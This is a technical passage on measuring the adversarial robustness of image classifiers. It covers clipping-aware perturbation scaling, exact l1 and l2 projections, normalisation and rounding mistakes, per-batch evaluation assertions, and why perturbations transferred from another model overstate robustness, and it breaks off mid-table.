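Clipping an image to the valid pixel range can make the perturbation smaller than the reported budget. For a three-pixel image $x = (0.9, 0.5, 0)$, a gradient in the direction $(1, 1, -1)$ and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3, the usual scaling multiplies the direction by $0.3/\sqrt{3} = 0.173$, since its length is $\sqrt{3}$. Adding the result to $x$ gives $(1.073, 0.673, -0.173)$, which clipping to $[0, 1]$ changes to $(1, 0.673, 0)$. The perturbation is now $(0.1, 0.173, 0)$, with length $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.03} = 0.2$, so an evaluator who reports $\varepsilon = 0.3$ overstates the size of the attack.

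Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, give a way to compute the scale that produces the intended length after clipping. For a direction $u$, they look for the factor $\eta$ that satisfies

$$\big\|\mathrm{clip}_{0,1}(x + \eta u) - x\big\|_2 = \varepsilon.$$

Attack code used to find such a factor approximately by binary search. Rauber and Bethge found an exact solution by writing the squared length after clipping as

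$$\sum_i \min\big(\eta^2 u_i^2,\; r_i^2\big),$$

where $r_i$ is the room that pixel $i$ has before it reaches the end of the range in its direction of travel. Plotted against $\eta^2$, this sum is a chain of straight segments. Each pixel adds to the slope until it runs out of room. The algorithm sorts the points at which pixels run out, finds the segment on which the sum reaches $\varepsilon^2$, and solves for $\eta$ there.

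In the example, the three pixels can move by at most 0.1, 0.5 and 0 before leaving the valid range. Pixel 1 therefore stops at $\eta = 0.1$, while pixel 2 can continue to $\eta = 0.5$. Between those two values, the squared length of the perturbation is $0.01 + \eta^2$. Setting this equal to 0.09 gives $\eta = \sqrt{0.08} = 0.283$, so the factor is 0.283 instead of 0.173. The new image is (1, 0.783, 0), and its distance from the original is exactly 0.3. The straight-line approximation predicts a rise in loss of 0.383 for this image, 40% more than the previous 0.273 for the same nominal budget.

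Sometimes no factor is large enough to reach the budget. In this example, the change has length $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.25} = 0.51$ when every pixel is at its limit, so it cannot reach a budget of 0.6 in this direction. Rauber and Bethge's NumPy listing would stop with an error here. An evaluator who adapts the listing should make it return the image with every pixel at its limit instead.

For the MNIST digit above, suppose all the gradient entries are the same size. Clipping removes the changes to 300 of the 784 pixels, so an $\ell_2$ perturbation with a nominal length of 1.5 has a real length of at most $1.5 \times \sqrt{484/784} = 1.18$. Real gradients are uneven, so the reduction could be smaller or larger. This is a problem when comparing two models by attacking each with its own gradients. If one model's gradient is spread over the background and the other's is concentrated on the grey edges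 of the strokes, clipping removes more of the first model's perturbation, and that model faces a weaker attack at the same stated budget. Recording the length of each perturbation after clipping would show this difference.

Clipping also shortens random noise, and Rauber and Bethge give noise attacks as the first application of their rescaling method. In an $\ell_2$ test, the random-noise control should therefore also be rescaled to correct for clipping. Otherwise the noise may do less damage than the gradient attack partly because it is smaller.

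### Why the order matters in the $\ell_2$ norm

After each step, PGD should replace the image with the nearest one that satisfies both the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range. With an $\ell_2$ budget, an evaluator might scale the perturbation down to fit the budget and then clip the image to the pixel range, or clip first and then scale. Either order gives an image that satisfies both constraints, but generally not the nearest one.

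Scaling and clipping are safe in either order. Clipping after scaling can only move a pixel back towards its original value, which shortens the perturbation. If the image is clipped first, scaling then moves it along a straight line towards the original. The clipped image and the original are both valid, so every image on the line between them is valid too.

To see the difference, suppose a step proposes to change the three-pixel image by (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), again with a budget of 0.3.

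| Method | Resulting change | Length | Distance from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale to the budget, then clip | (0.100, 0.173, 0) | 0.200 | 0.719 |
| Clip to the range, then scale | (0.059, 0.294, 0) | 0.300 | 0.698 |
| Exact projection | (0.100, 0.283, 0) | 0.300 | 0.676 |

Clipping first uses the whole budget but pulls pixel 1 back from its limit for no reason.

The exact projection follows from a short calculation. Let $v$ be the proposed perturbation and $z$ the one we want. We minimise $\frac12\sum_i (z_i - v_i)^2$ subject to $\sum_i z_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2$ and $-x_i \le z_i \le 1 - x_i$. Introducing a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ for the budget splits the problem into separate problems for each pixel, namely to minimise

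$$\tfrac12 (z_i - v_i)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2} z_i^2$$

within the pixel's limits. This is a parabola with its lowest point at $v_i/(1+\lambda)$. If that point is outside the limits, the best allowed value is the nearer limit. So

$$z_i = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{v_i}{1+\lambda},\; -x_i,\; 1 - x_i\Big),$$

with the same $\lambda$ for every pixel. In other words, the exact projection shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor and then clips it, with the factor chosen so that the length is right after clipping. Rauber and Bethge's algorithm computes just such a factor. It therefore doubles as an exact $\ell_2$ projection, as long as the code leaves the factor at 1 when clipping alone already brings the perturbation within the budget.

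In an attack with many steps, the difference is often small. Suppose PGD takes steps of length 0.1 in the same direction $(1, 1, -1)$, and scales and then clips after each one. The length of the perturbation reaches 0.278 after five steps and settles at about 0.284. Pixel 1 stays at its limit while later steps keep adding to pixel 2, so the perturbation regains most of the length that clipping would remove in a single-step attack.

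### Why PGD has to clip at every step

If the same attack scaled the perturbation after every step but clipped the image only once, at the end, it would recover none of the length lost to clipping. The perturbation would grow to (0.173, 0.173, −0.173), where its length reaches the budget, and stay there for the remaining steps. The final clip would then reduce its length to 0.2.

Under $\ell_\infty$, late clipping doesn't take budget from other pixels, but it can still push the attack in the wrong direction. If the current image is out of range, PGD computes the next gradient at an input that the model will never receive in the test. Suppose pixel 1 has reached 1.05, where darkening pixel 2 raises the loss, but at 1.00 lightening pixel 2 raises it. The attack darkens pixel 2, and the final clip then returns pixel 1 to 1.00, where the darker pixel 2 lowers the loss.

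### The $\ell_1$ norm, where the range matters most

The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes, $\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$. Attacks with an $\ell_1$ budget tend to change a few pixels by a lot. The usual $\ell_1$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, compared with 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ (Croce and Hein, 2021, *Mind the Box*). If the loss were linear and pixel values had no range limit, the best $\ell_1$ perturbation would change only the pixel value with the largest gradient, and change it by 12, but the valid range lets a pixel value change by at most 1.

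When pixel values must stay in the valid range, the best perturbation moves the value with the largest gradient to its limit, then the value with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. Croce and Hein calculated that, for an image of uniformly random values, this changes more than $2\varepsilon$ values on average, or more than 24 at a budget of 12. This is roughly as expected, because a random value can move by 1/2 on average before reaching its limit.

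Earlier $\ell_1$ versions of PGD projected the perturbation onto the $\ell_1$ budget and then clipped it. The ordinary $\ell_1$ projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, stopping at zero. For the same three-pixel image and proposal (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), but with an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.3, it subtracts 0.4 from the size of each change, leaving (0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Clipping then removes the last change, so the attack uses only 0.2 of the budget. The exact projection subtracts 0.3 instead and clips the result to (0.1, 0.2, 0), which uses the full 0.3.

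Croce and Hein proved that the approximate projection is never farther from the original image in the $\ell_1$ norm than the exact one, and that it is strictly nearer under fairly weak conditions. As a result, an attack that uses the approximation leaves part of the allowed set unexplored. They also showed that the exact projection takes $O(d \log d)$ time, the same as the ordinary $\ell_1$ projection, so speed is no reason to prefer the approximation.

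"Mind the Box" tested both projections in several attacks on two CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images and 100 steps. The exact projection produced higher losses and lower accuracies in almost every case. The improvement was slight for the two older attacks and larger for the paper's own attack, $\ell_1$-APGD. On a model trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, accuracy at an $\ell_1$ budget of 12 was 14.2% under SLIDE, one of the older attacks, and 8.0% under $\ell_1$-APGD. The projection doesn't explain that whole gap, because $\ell_1$-APGD also adapts its step size and the number of values it changes as it runs.

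Square Attack, which searches without gradients, had the same problem. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Its $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions clip each candidate to the valid range, but Croce and Hein found that this worked poorly for $\ell_1$. They made the $\ell_1$ attack more effective by enlarging each candidate threefold and then projecting it exactly.

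These changes affected published results. Two models were less robust than their developers had reported. Their $\ell_1$ robust accuracies at a budget of 12 fell from 54.0% and 53.0% to 46.8% and 46.5% under Croce and Hein's full set of attacks, though some of the drop must come from using several attacks and restarts.

### Keeping a general optimiser in range

PGD works with a fixed budget. Other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, often with a general-purpose optimiser such as Adam, which adapts its steps using a running record of past gradients. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* minimises

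$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $f$ is zero or negative exactly when the model gives the label the attacker wants, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The valid range is the only constraint left, and the paper compares three ways to enforce it.

Projected descent clips the image after every step, as PGD does. This can interfere with an optimiser that uses information from earlier steps. For example, if momentum has built up while a pixel is getting brighter, clipping returns the pixel to 1 but doesn't reset the momentum, which keeps pushing the pixel upwards even after the gradient has changed sign. Plain PGD avoids this problem because its sign steps don't use momentum.

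Another option is to put the clipping inside the objective, replacing $f(x+\delta)$ with $f(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta))$. The optimiser can then change $\delta$ without constraint, and only the clipped image reaches the model. The drawback is that the gradient of $f$ is zero for any pixel outside the valid range. If a pixel has drifted to 1.3, for example, changing it to 1.2 makes no difference to the clipped image. The gradient of $f$ therefore won't move the pixel back below 1, even if that would help.

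The paper's own attack avoids clipping by changing variables. It optimises a new variable $w$ and sets each pixel to

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big).$$

Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, every value of $w_i$ gives a valid pixel, but the derivative with respect to $w_i$ becomes small near the ends of the pixel range. For a pixel value $q$, it is $2q(1-q)$, which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only about 0.02 when $q = 0.01$. A pure black pixel corresponds to $w_i = -\infty$, where the derivative is zero. Code therefore has to start black and white pixels slightly inside the range, or stretch the formula slightly, as the paper does. Even then, these pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image, have very small gradients at first. Adam partly makes up for this because it adjusts the step size for each variable separately.

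The paper evaluates all three methods on 1,000 random MNIST instances. With the best choice of $f$, every attack succeeded, so the paper compares the methods by the mean $\ell_2$ length of their perturbations, where shorter is better.

| Wrong label the attacker wants | Projected descent | Clipping inside the objective | Change of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest to reach | 1.95 | 2.18 | 1.94 |
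| Chosen at random | 3.41 | 4.11 | 3.47 |
| Hardest to reach | 5.89 | 7.50 | 6.03 |

Clipping inside the objective produced perturbations 12% to 27% longer than projected descent did, while the other two methods were within 3% of each other. The momentum problem therefore seems to have done little harm here, even though the attack used Adam. The choice of $f$ made a bigger difference, up to a factor of three.

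The change of variables guarantees a valid image but doesn't keep the perturbation within a given $\varepsilon$. Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018), in *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, adapted it to enforce both limits. For each pixel, they find the interval that satisfies both limits, as in the $\ell_\infty$ case above, and write the pixel as the middle of the interval plus $\tanh(r_i)$ times half its width, so the pixel can never leave the interval. For a black pixel with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the interval runs from 0 to 0.2, so the attack starts at 0.1 instead of the original image's value of 0.

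To show why this might help, Addad and colleagues attacked a picture of a guitar so that the model would label it a potpie, changing pixels by at most 4 grey levels out of 255. The attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* produced 95% confidence in the wrong label, which fell to 88% when they clipped the result to that limit. Their own attack produced 96%. This example uses only one picture, and they clipped to the perturbation limit, not the valid pixel range. The clipped attack still succeeded, so the example shows only a small loss of confidence from clipping.

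### What clipping only at the end can cost

Clipping can weaken an attack much more when the attack concentrates its changes on a few pixels. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tested an $\ell_1$ version of DeepFool on VGG-16, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs. DeepFool treats the model's decision boundary as flat, steps to it, and repeats. The $\ell_1$ version fooled the network on almost 100% of images while changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels. When they clipped the finished images to the range from 0 to 255, the fooling rate fell to 13%.

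Clipping inside the attack's loop didn't improve this result. A likely reason is that the $\ell_1$ step puts the whole change on the pixel value with the most influence. Once that value reaches its limit, clipping cancels each further push, but the attack may keep choosing the same value. SparseFool, the attack that Modas and colleagues designed as a replacement, changes one value at a time. If that value reaches its limit before the image reaches the boundary, SparseFool excludes it from later steps, so the next step has to change a different value. An attack therefore needs to clip at every step and also make up for the clipped change by altering other values.

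Modas and colleagues consider late clipping a minor problem for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because these make small changes to nearly every pixel and few values leave the range. This is reasonable for photographs and small perturbation budgets, but less so for MNIST, where most pixels start at the minimum value and any decrease takes them out of the range.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, compare late and early enforcement more cleanly, though for a different limit: a cap on the change to any single pixel value, added to an $\ell_1$ budget and the valid range. Like the $\ell_1$ projection above, their exact projection subtracts a common amount from every change and then clips, but it includes the cap in each pixel's limits. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network on 4,750 correctly classified images, with an $\ell_1$ budget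 of 4 and a cap of 16/255. In one condition, they ran the attack without the cap and then cut the finished perturbation down to it, while in the other they enforced the cap at every step.

$\ell_1$-APGD had a success rate of 46.7% when its perturbation was cut to fit the cap after the attack finished, compared with 92.2% when the attack enforced the cap throughout. For FMN, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, the rates were 3.8% and 91.9%. The final perturbations obeyed the same limits in both conditions, so the difference comes from whether the attack could move the excess to other pixels. FMN's success rate probably fell further because FMN is designed to stop just past the decision boundary, where removing almost any part of the perturbation undoes the attack.

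Clipping to the valid range alone would probably cause smaller losses than these. Without the cap, the largest change to a pixel value was typically about 0.3, so a cap of 0.063 removed around four-fifths of it. The valid range rarely limits changes to a photograph that much. Still, an evaluator who ran only the late version of FMN would have concluded that the network resisted 96% of attacks under these limits, when it resisted about 8%.

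The same study found that a larger allowed set doesn't always make an attack more successful. On an ImageNet model, $\ell_1$-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation was also allowed in the uncapped test, so the uncapped search must have missed many perturbations that would have succeeded. An unclipped attack might similarly do worse than a clipped one, so high accuracy under attack doesn't show that the images were valid.

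An evaluator can only know that the perturbed images are valid by checking them. Shirian and colleagues count a changed label as a success only if the code confirms that the image meets every limit. In the basic test, the evaluator can check after the attack that every pixel value is between 0 and 1 and that the perturbation's norm is at most $\varepsilon$, with a small tolerance for floating-point error.

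## Mistakes of scale, normalisation and rounding

Checking that an image is valid and within the perturbation budget only works if the pixel values, their limits and ε are all in the same units. If the units differ, the evaluation loop still runs and returns an accuracy, but for a much larger or smaller perturbation than the evaluator intended.

### Grey levels and fractions

A budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0–1 scale. If the evaluator enters ε = 8 for images on the 0–1 scale, FGSM adds or subtracts 8 at each pixel value, and clipping then sets the result to 1 or 0. The original picture is lost because each value now depends only on the sign of its gradient. Every model's accuracy, even a robust one's, falls close to chance, and random noise of the same size lowers it just as much.

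The opposite mistake is to use ε = 8/255 with images on the 0–255 scale. No value then changes by more than about 3% of one grey level, so accuracy under attack is almost the same as clean accuracy and every model looks robust. The clipping limits can also be on the wrong scale. Clipping 0–255 images to between 0 and 1 makes them almost completely black.

Dividing pixel values by 255 twice is hard to notice. Many image loaders already convert to the 0–1 scale, and code that divides again leaves every value below 0.004. If the developer trained the model with the same code, its clean accuracy may look normal, but a perturbation budget of 8/255 is eight times the difference between black and white.

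### Normalised inputs

Most networks for photographs take normalised pixel values. The code subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, so a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 becomes $u = (x - \mu)/\sigma$. The documentation of Albumentations, an image-processing library, gives the usual ImageNet means as 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, with standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Normalisation also changes the valid range and the perturbation budget.

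| Channel | Valid range after normalisation | 8/255 after normalisation | Grey levels left if clipped to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −2.118 to 2.249 | 0.137 | 124 to 182 |
| Green | −2.036 to 2.429 | 0.140 | 116 to 173 |
| Blue | −1.804 to 2.640 | 0.139 | 104 to 161 |

An evaluator who applies a budget of 8/255 directly to normalised images changes a red value by only 0.031 × 0.229 = 0.0072, or 1.8 grey levels. That is 23% of the intended budget, so the measured accuracy is too high.

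Clipping normalised images to between 0 and 1 damages them even when nobody has attacked them. Normalised 0 is a mid-grey and normalised 1 a slightly lighter grey, so clipping replaces everything darker or brighter with one of those two shades. The resulting errors look like successes for the attack, which makes the classifier seem less robust than it is. The ε = 0 control reveals the mistake because accuracy drops even though the images haven't been perturbed.

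Unit mistakes can also bias a comparison between models. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, found that two common versions of the Inception-v3 network scale their inputs differently, one to between −0.5 and 0.5 and the other to between −1 and 1. Adding 8/255 to the scaled input changes a pixel by 8 grey levels in the first version but only 4 in the second. The second would probably look more robust because its images were perturbed half as much.

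### Putting the normalisation inside the model

One remedy is to convert the budget and limits for each channel, as in the table. For FGSM, this gives exactly the right answer. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u},$$

and $\sigma$ is positive, so the gradient has the same sign in both units. Inkawhich, in *Adversarial Example Generation*, the PyTorch tutorial, relies on this. The code computes the gradient on the normalised image, converts the image back to pixel values, takes the FGSM step and clips there, and normalises the result again.

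An $\ell_2$ attack needs more care because the three channels have different standard deviations. In normalised units, the gradient points in a slightly different direction, and a sphere of radius ε around the image becomes an ellipsoid.

It is simpler to treat normalisation as the first layer of the model:

```
model(x) = network((x - mean) / std)      # x is between 0 and 1
```

If the classifier normalises its own input, the attack receives pixel values and gradients with respect to pixel values, so ε and the clipping limits need no conversion. In the library described by Nicolae and colleagues, the classifier object always does this. The user gives it the valid range of the data, a number to subtract and a number to divide by. The evaluator then needs to remove normalisation from the data loader, or the network receives images normalised twice and its clean accuracy falls.

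Some attack libraries accept normalised images and undo the normalisation internally. In *set_normalization_used*, talrub (2024), a user of one such library, asked why this was necessary when the model had been trained on normalised images. It is necessary because the budget and the valid range are defined for pixels, whatever the network was trained on. If a library is designed for values between 0 and 1 and the user doesn't specify that the images are normalised, it can both use too small a step and clip to the wrong range.

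### Models with different preprocessing

The models in a transfer test often preprocess images differently. If the evaluator passes the reference model's normalised images to the target, the target may misclassify them because of the scaling alone, making the attack seem stronger than it is. Storing the perturbed images as ordinary pixels and letting each model apply its own preprocessing avoids this error. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) took a similar approach with 497 images prepared for VGG or Inception networks, mapping the perturbed images back to the 0–255 range before measuring the results.

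Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, make the same recommendation from the attacker's side. Someone who attacks a photo-tagging service can study their own copy of the classifier, but can only send the real service an image file. The service then does any cropping, resizing or normalisation, and the attacker has no access to those steps.

Resizing can weaken a perturbation considerably. Halving an image's width and height by averaging replaces each block of four pixels with one. If the perturbation adds or subtracts ε at random for each pixel, the average absolute change after resizing is 0.375ε, and blocks with two increases and two decreases don't change at all. The attack should therefore perturb the image at its stored size and compute gradients through the reference model's resizing step. A target with a different input size will still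 average the perturbation differently, and a transfer test includes this effect.

FGSM doesn't change pixels outside the reference model's crop, because their gradient is zero. A target model that uses a wider crop therefore receives an image with an unperturbed border around the perturbed area.

Image size also affects what an $\ell_2$ budget means. A budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by 2.3 grey levels in a CIFAR-10 image but by only 0.33 in a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Evaluators should therefore report the image size with any $\ell_2$ budget.

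### Rounding to whole grey levels

An attack computes with decimals, but an 8-bit image holds only whole grey levels. A budget of ε = 0.03 is 7.65 levels. Rounding to the nearest level turns a change of 7.65 into 8, which is 0.0314 and exceeds the budget by about 5%. Rounding towards the original value gives 7, which leaves part of the budget unused. It is better to choose a whole number of levels from the start, such as 8/255.

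Rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, so, as Bonnet and colleagues point out, rounding cancels the attack completely when ε is below half a level and enlarges every change to a full level when ε is between half a level and one.

Perturbations whose size varies between pixel values were modelled as a random direction of fixed length. In this model, rounding shortens a perturbation when its root-mean-square change is below about 0.28 levels and lengthens it above that. At 0.2 levels, rounding would leave only about 1.2% of the values changed. At the 2.3 levels of the CIFAR-10 example, it would lengthen the perturbation by less than 1%.

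The MNIST test described earlier avoids the problem because its budget of 0.2 is exactly 51 levels. Bu and colleagues ran FGSM on 10,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3, or 76.5 levels. Converting the perturbed images to 8-bit reduced the attack's success rate from 98.61% to 98.58%, a difference of three images. When they changed the budget to 76/255, the difference disappeared.

### Attacks that stop at the decision boundary

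Rounding weakens attacks far more when they search for the smallest successful perturbation. Bu and colleagues tested published attack tools with their default settings on 100 ImageNet photographs. BIM, which repeats FGSM in steps of whole grey levels, succeeded on 100% of images before and after rounding. Rounding cut DeepFool's success rate from 100% to 23% and the Carlini–Wagner $\ell_2$ attack's from 100% to 10%.

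The Carlini–Wagner result applies to the unmodified public code. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which introduced the attack, describes a repair step that changes one pixel value at a time after rounding. The success rates reported in that paper are for valid 8-bit images. Bu and colleagues confirmed on MNIST that this step recovers much of the attack success lost to rounding.

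Even BIM became fragile when run through Foolbox, a library that by default moves each successful image back towards the original until it only just fools the model. After conversion, 90% of those images no longer fooled the model. BIM's steps were the same as before, so the likely cause is the move back towards the original, which leaves pixel values between grey levels and the image barely past the decision boundary.

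The rounding rule also affects an attack's success rate. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, attacked an Inception-v3 network on CIFAR-100 images. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 24% of images after rounding to the nearest level, but on 89% after truncation, which drops the decimals. Rounding cancels a change of −0.2 levels in a pixel, whereas truncation turns it into −1. Truncation therefore keeps roughly half of the small changes and enlarges them, so the attack still succeeds partly because the perturbation has grown. PGD, with a much larger maximum perturbation of 0.3, succeeded on 98% of images after either operation.

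A model can thus appear to resist an attack that failed only because of rounding. Bonnet and colleagues tested this by choosing whether to round each pixel up or down, using the gradient to find the smallest change that still fooled the model. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this nearly restored the success rates lost to ordinary rounding. Successful 8-bit images therefore existed close to the originals, but rounding to the nearest level had missed them.

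Rounding can also undo attacks on adversarially trained models, although these attacks usually require larger perturbations. Bonnet and colleagues show four PGD examples saved as PNG files. After saving, an ordinary ResNet-50 again labelled all four correctly, and an adversarially trained version did so for three, even though the perturbations for that model had root-mean-square sizes of 7 to 12 levels. These selected examples don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that distance from the decision boundary matters as well as the size of the perturbation.

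### When to round, and how to save

Whether to round depends on the claim. The allowed set $S(x)$ includes images with pixel values that 8-bit files cannot store, so the accuracy measured under an unrounded attack could be lower than the robust accuracy on real 8-bit images. A claim about image files should therefore be based on rounded images.

For an $\ell_\infty$ test, the easiest way to get valid 8-bit images is to make ε, the PGD step size and the random start whole numbers of grey levels. Every intermediate image is then valid too, apart from tiny floating-point errors. Rounding after every step can also work. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) reports that rounding only slightly increased the size of the perturbations and the number of queries to the model. But if PGD's steps are smaller than half a grey level, rounding cancels each one and the attack never leaves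 its starting point.

An evaluator who saves the perturbed images should use a lossless format such as PNG. JPEG compression changes pixel values more than rounding does, and can weaken the perturbation or make it exceed the allowed size. The code should also round pixel values before converting them to integers, because many conversions truncate. A value that should be 108 may be stored as 107.99999, which truncation turns into 107.

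### Assertions for every batch

A few assertions inside the evaluation loop catch most of these mistakes. They belong before any model's normalisation, where `x` and `x_adv` should both be pixel values between 0 and 1. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack:

```
assert x.min() >= 0 and x.max() <= 1
assert x.max() > 0.5              # fails if divided by 255 twice
assert x_adv.min() >= 0 and x_adv.max() <= 1

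change = max(abs(x_adv - x))      # largest change in the batch
assert 0.99 * eps <= change <= eps + 0.000001

x_clip = clip(x, 0, 1)            # same clipping as in the attack
for each target model m:
    assert m gives x_clip the same labels as x
    clean_correct[m] += number of images in x_clip that m labels correctly
```

The lower limit on `change` catches an attack that never uses its budget. For an $\ell_2$ attack, the evaluator should instead check the length of each image's perturbation, allowing for images that have no room to reach the full budget. If the images are meant to be 8-bit, another assertion should check that every value of `255 * x_adv` is within 0.001 of a whole number.

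At the end of the run, `clean_correct` should match each model's known clean accuracy. Comparing labels within a batch can't replace this check, because normalising twice affects `x` and `x_clip` equally.

The next table gives typical readings for FGSM with an intended budget of 8 grey levels on photographs that contain both black and white pixels.

| Set-up | Range of perturbed values | Largest change | Clean accuracy after clipping |
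|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 to 1 | 0.031 | Unchanged |
| ε = 8 on 0–1 images | 0 to 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| ε = 8/255 on 0–255 images, clipped to 0–255 | 0 to 255 | 0.031 | Unchanged |
| ε = 8/255 on normalised images, no clipping | −2.15 to 2.67 | 0.031 | Unchanged |
| Normalised images clipped to 0–1 | 0 to 1 | 2.12 | Lower |

No single column distinguishes the correct set-up from all four mistakes. If the evaluator saves the images and scores them later, the assertions should run again on the reloaded files. That second run needs a wider tolerance on `change`, of half a grey level, if ε isn't a whole number of levels.

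## Why perturbations made for one model overstate the robustness of another

A comparison can be unfair even when the evaluator clips correctly, uses the right units and applies the full perturbation budget. In the basic test, the attack is tailored only to the base model's weaknesses, so the gap between the two models' scores reflects differences in both their robustness and the strength of the attack against each.

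### How much harm one step does

Let $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $g_{\mathrm{tar}}$ be the loss gradients of the reference model and the target model at the same image. In the straight-line approximation behind FGSM, a step of size $\varepsilon$ along the signs of the reference gradient changes the target's loss by

$$\varepsilon\,\langle \mathrm{sgn}(g_{\mathrm{ref}}),\, g_{\mathrm{tar}}\rangle = \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sgn}(g_{\mathrm{ref},i})\, g_{\mathrm{tar},i}.$$

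A step along the signs of the target's own gradient raises that loss by

$$\varepsilon\,\|g_{\mathrm{tar}}\|_1 = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_{\mathrm{tar},i}|.$$

The second amount is never smaller than the first. Multiplying a number by +1 or −1 gives at most its absolute value, so each term of the first sum is at most the matching term of the second. The two are equal only if the signs agree at every pixel where the target's gradient isn't zero. The target's own step is still at least as harmful after clipping.

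The ratio of the two amounts, $r$, measures how much of the available harm a transferred step does. Before clipping, and if the reference gradient has no zero entries, it has a simple form. Suppose the signs agree on pixels that carry a share $a$ of $\|g_{\mathrm{tar}}\|_1$. Those pixels raise the loss and the rest lower it, so

$$r = a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1.$$

When the two models' gradients agree on 75% of the gradient, the transferred step does half the harm, and at 50% it does none. Below 50%, the step lowers the target's loss and raises its confidence in the correct label. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the step follows the gradient itself, so $r$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

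If the two models had nothing in common, the signs of their gradients would agree only by chance, and the transferred attack would be no better than random noise. For a CIFAR-10 image with gradient entries of equal size, $r$ would average zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.018.

Mądry and colleagues trained the same MNIST network twice from different random weights and measured the angles between the two copies' gradients. For the same image, the copies' gradients were somewhat correlated, whereas a single network's gradients at two random images looked unrelated. When they trained both copies on FGSM images instead, the correlation weakened significantly and accuracy on transferred images rose significantly. Adversarial training can therefore raise a model's accuracy on transferred images by making its gradients less similar to other models' gradients, even if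 it doesn't make the model harder to fool.

### Two equally fragile models

An example with two classifiers of two-pixel images shows how misleading this can be. Model A has the score $z_A = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5$, model B has the score $z_B = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5$, and each predicts "yes" when its score is positive. Both give the image (0.5, 0.5), whose true label is "yes", a score of 1. The absolute values of each model's weights sum to 5, so the two models are equally robust on this image, withstanding any $\ell_\infty$ budget below 0.2 and failing above it.

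An evaluator now runs FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, using each model in turn as the reference.

| Reference model | Perturbed image | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The model whose gradients are used to make the perturbations fails, and the other looks robust. Darkening pixel 1 harms both models, but any change to pixel 2 that harms one helps the other. Pixel 1 accounts for 3/5 of each gradient, so $r = 2 \times 0.6 - 1 = 0.2$. Because the target is linear, a transferred attack with a budget of 0.3 does as much harm as the target's own attack with a budget of $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. The evaluator would therefore report a budget of 0.3 after testing the equivalent of 0.06.

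No FGSM image made from A fools B at any budget, although an attack computed on B itself succeeds at any budget above 0.2. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the image made from A moves towards (0, 1), where clipping stops it, and B still gives that image a score of 0.5.

The test can also rank two models in the wrong order. If B's bias is −1.7 instead of −1.5, its score on the original image is 0.8 and it fails above a budget of 0.16, so it is less robust than A. But when the perturbation is made for A, A still fails with a score of −0.5 and B still passes with a score of 0.5.

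### One target, several reference models

Deep networks aren't linear, so the size of the effect has to be measured. The cleanest experiment keeps the target fixed and changes only the source of the images. Mądry and colleagues did this in 2017 for two networks they had trained on PGD images. They took gradients from the target itself, from a second copy trained the same way from new random weights, and from a third network. On MNIST, the third network had a different architecture. On CIFAR-10, it was a copy trained only on clean images.

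The MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 98.8%. Its accuracies at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ were:

| Attack | Target's own gradients | Second copy | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | 95.7% | – |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong label | 92.7% | – | – |
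| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% | 97.0% | – |
| The same, seeking confident errors | 93.9% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The Carlini–Wagner loss compares the score of the correct class with the scores of the wrong ones. Under the strongest attack, the network misclassified 10.7% of the images when the attack used the network's own gradients, but only 4.3% when it used the second copy's gradients.

The CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and the budget was 8 grey levels.

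| Attack | Target's own gradients | Second copy | Copy trained on clean images |
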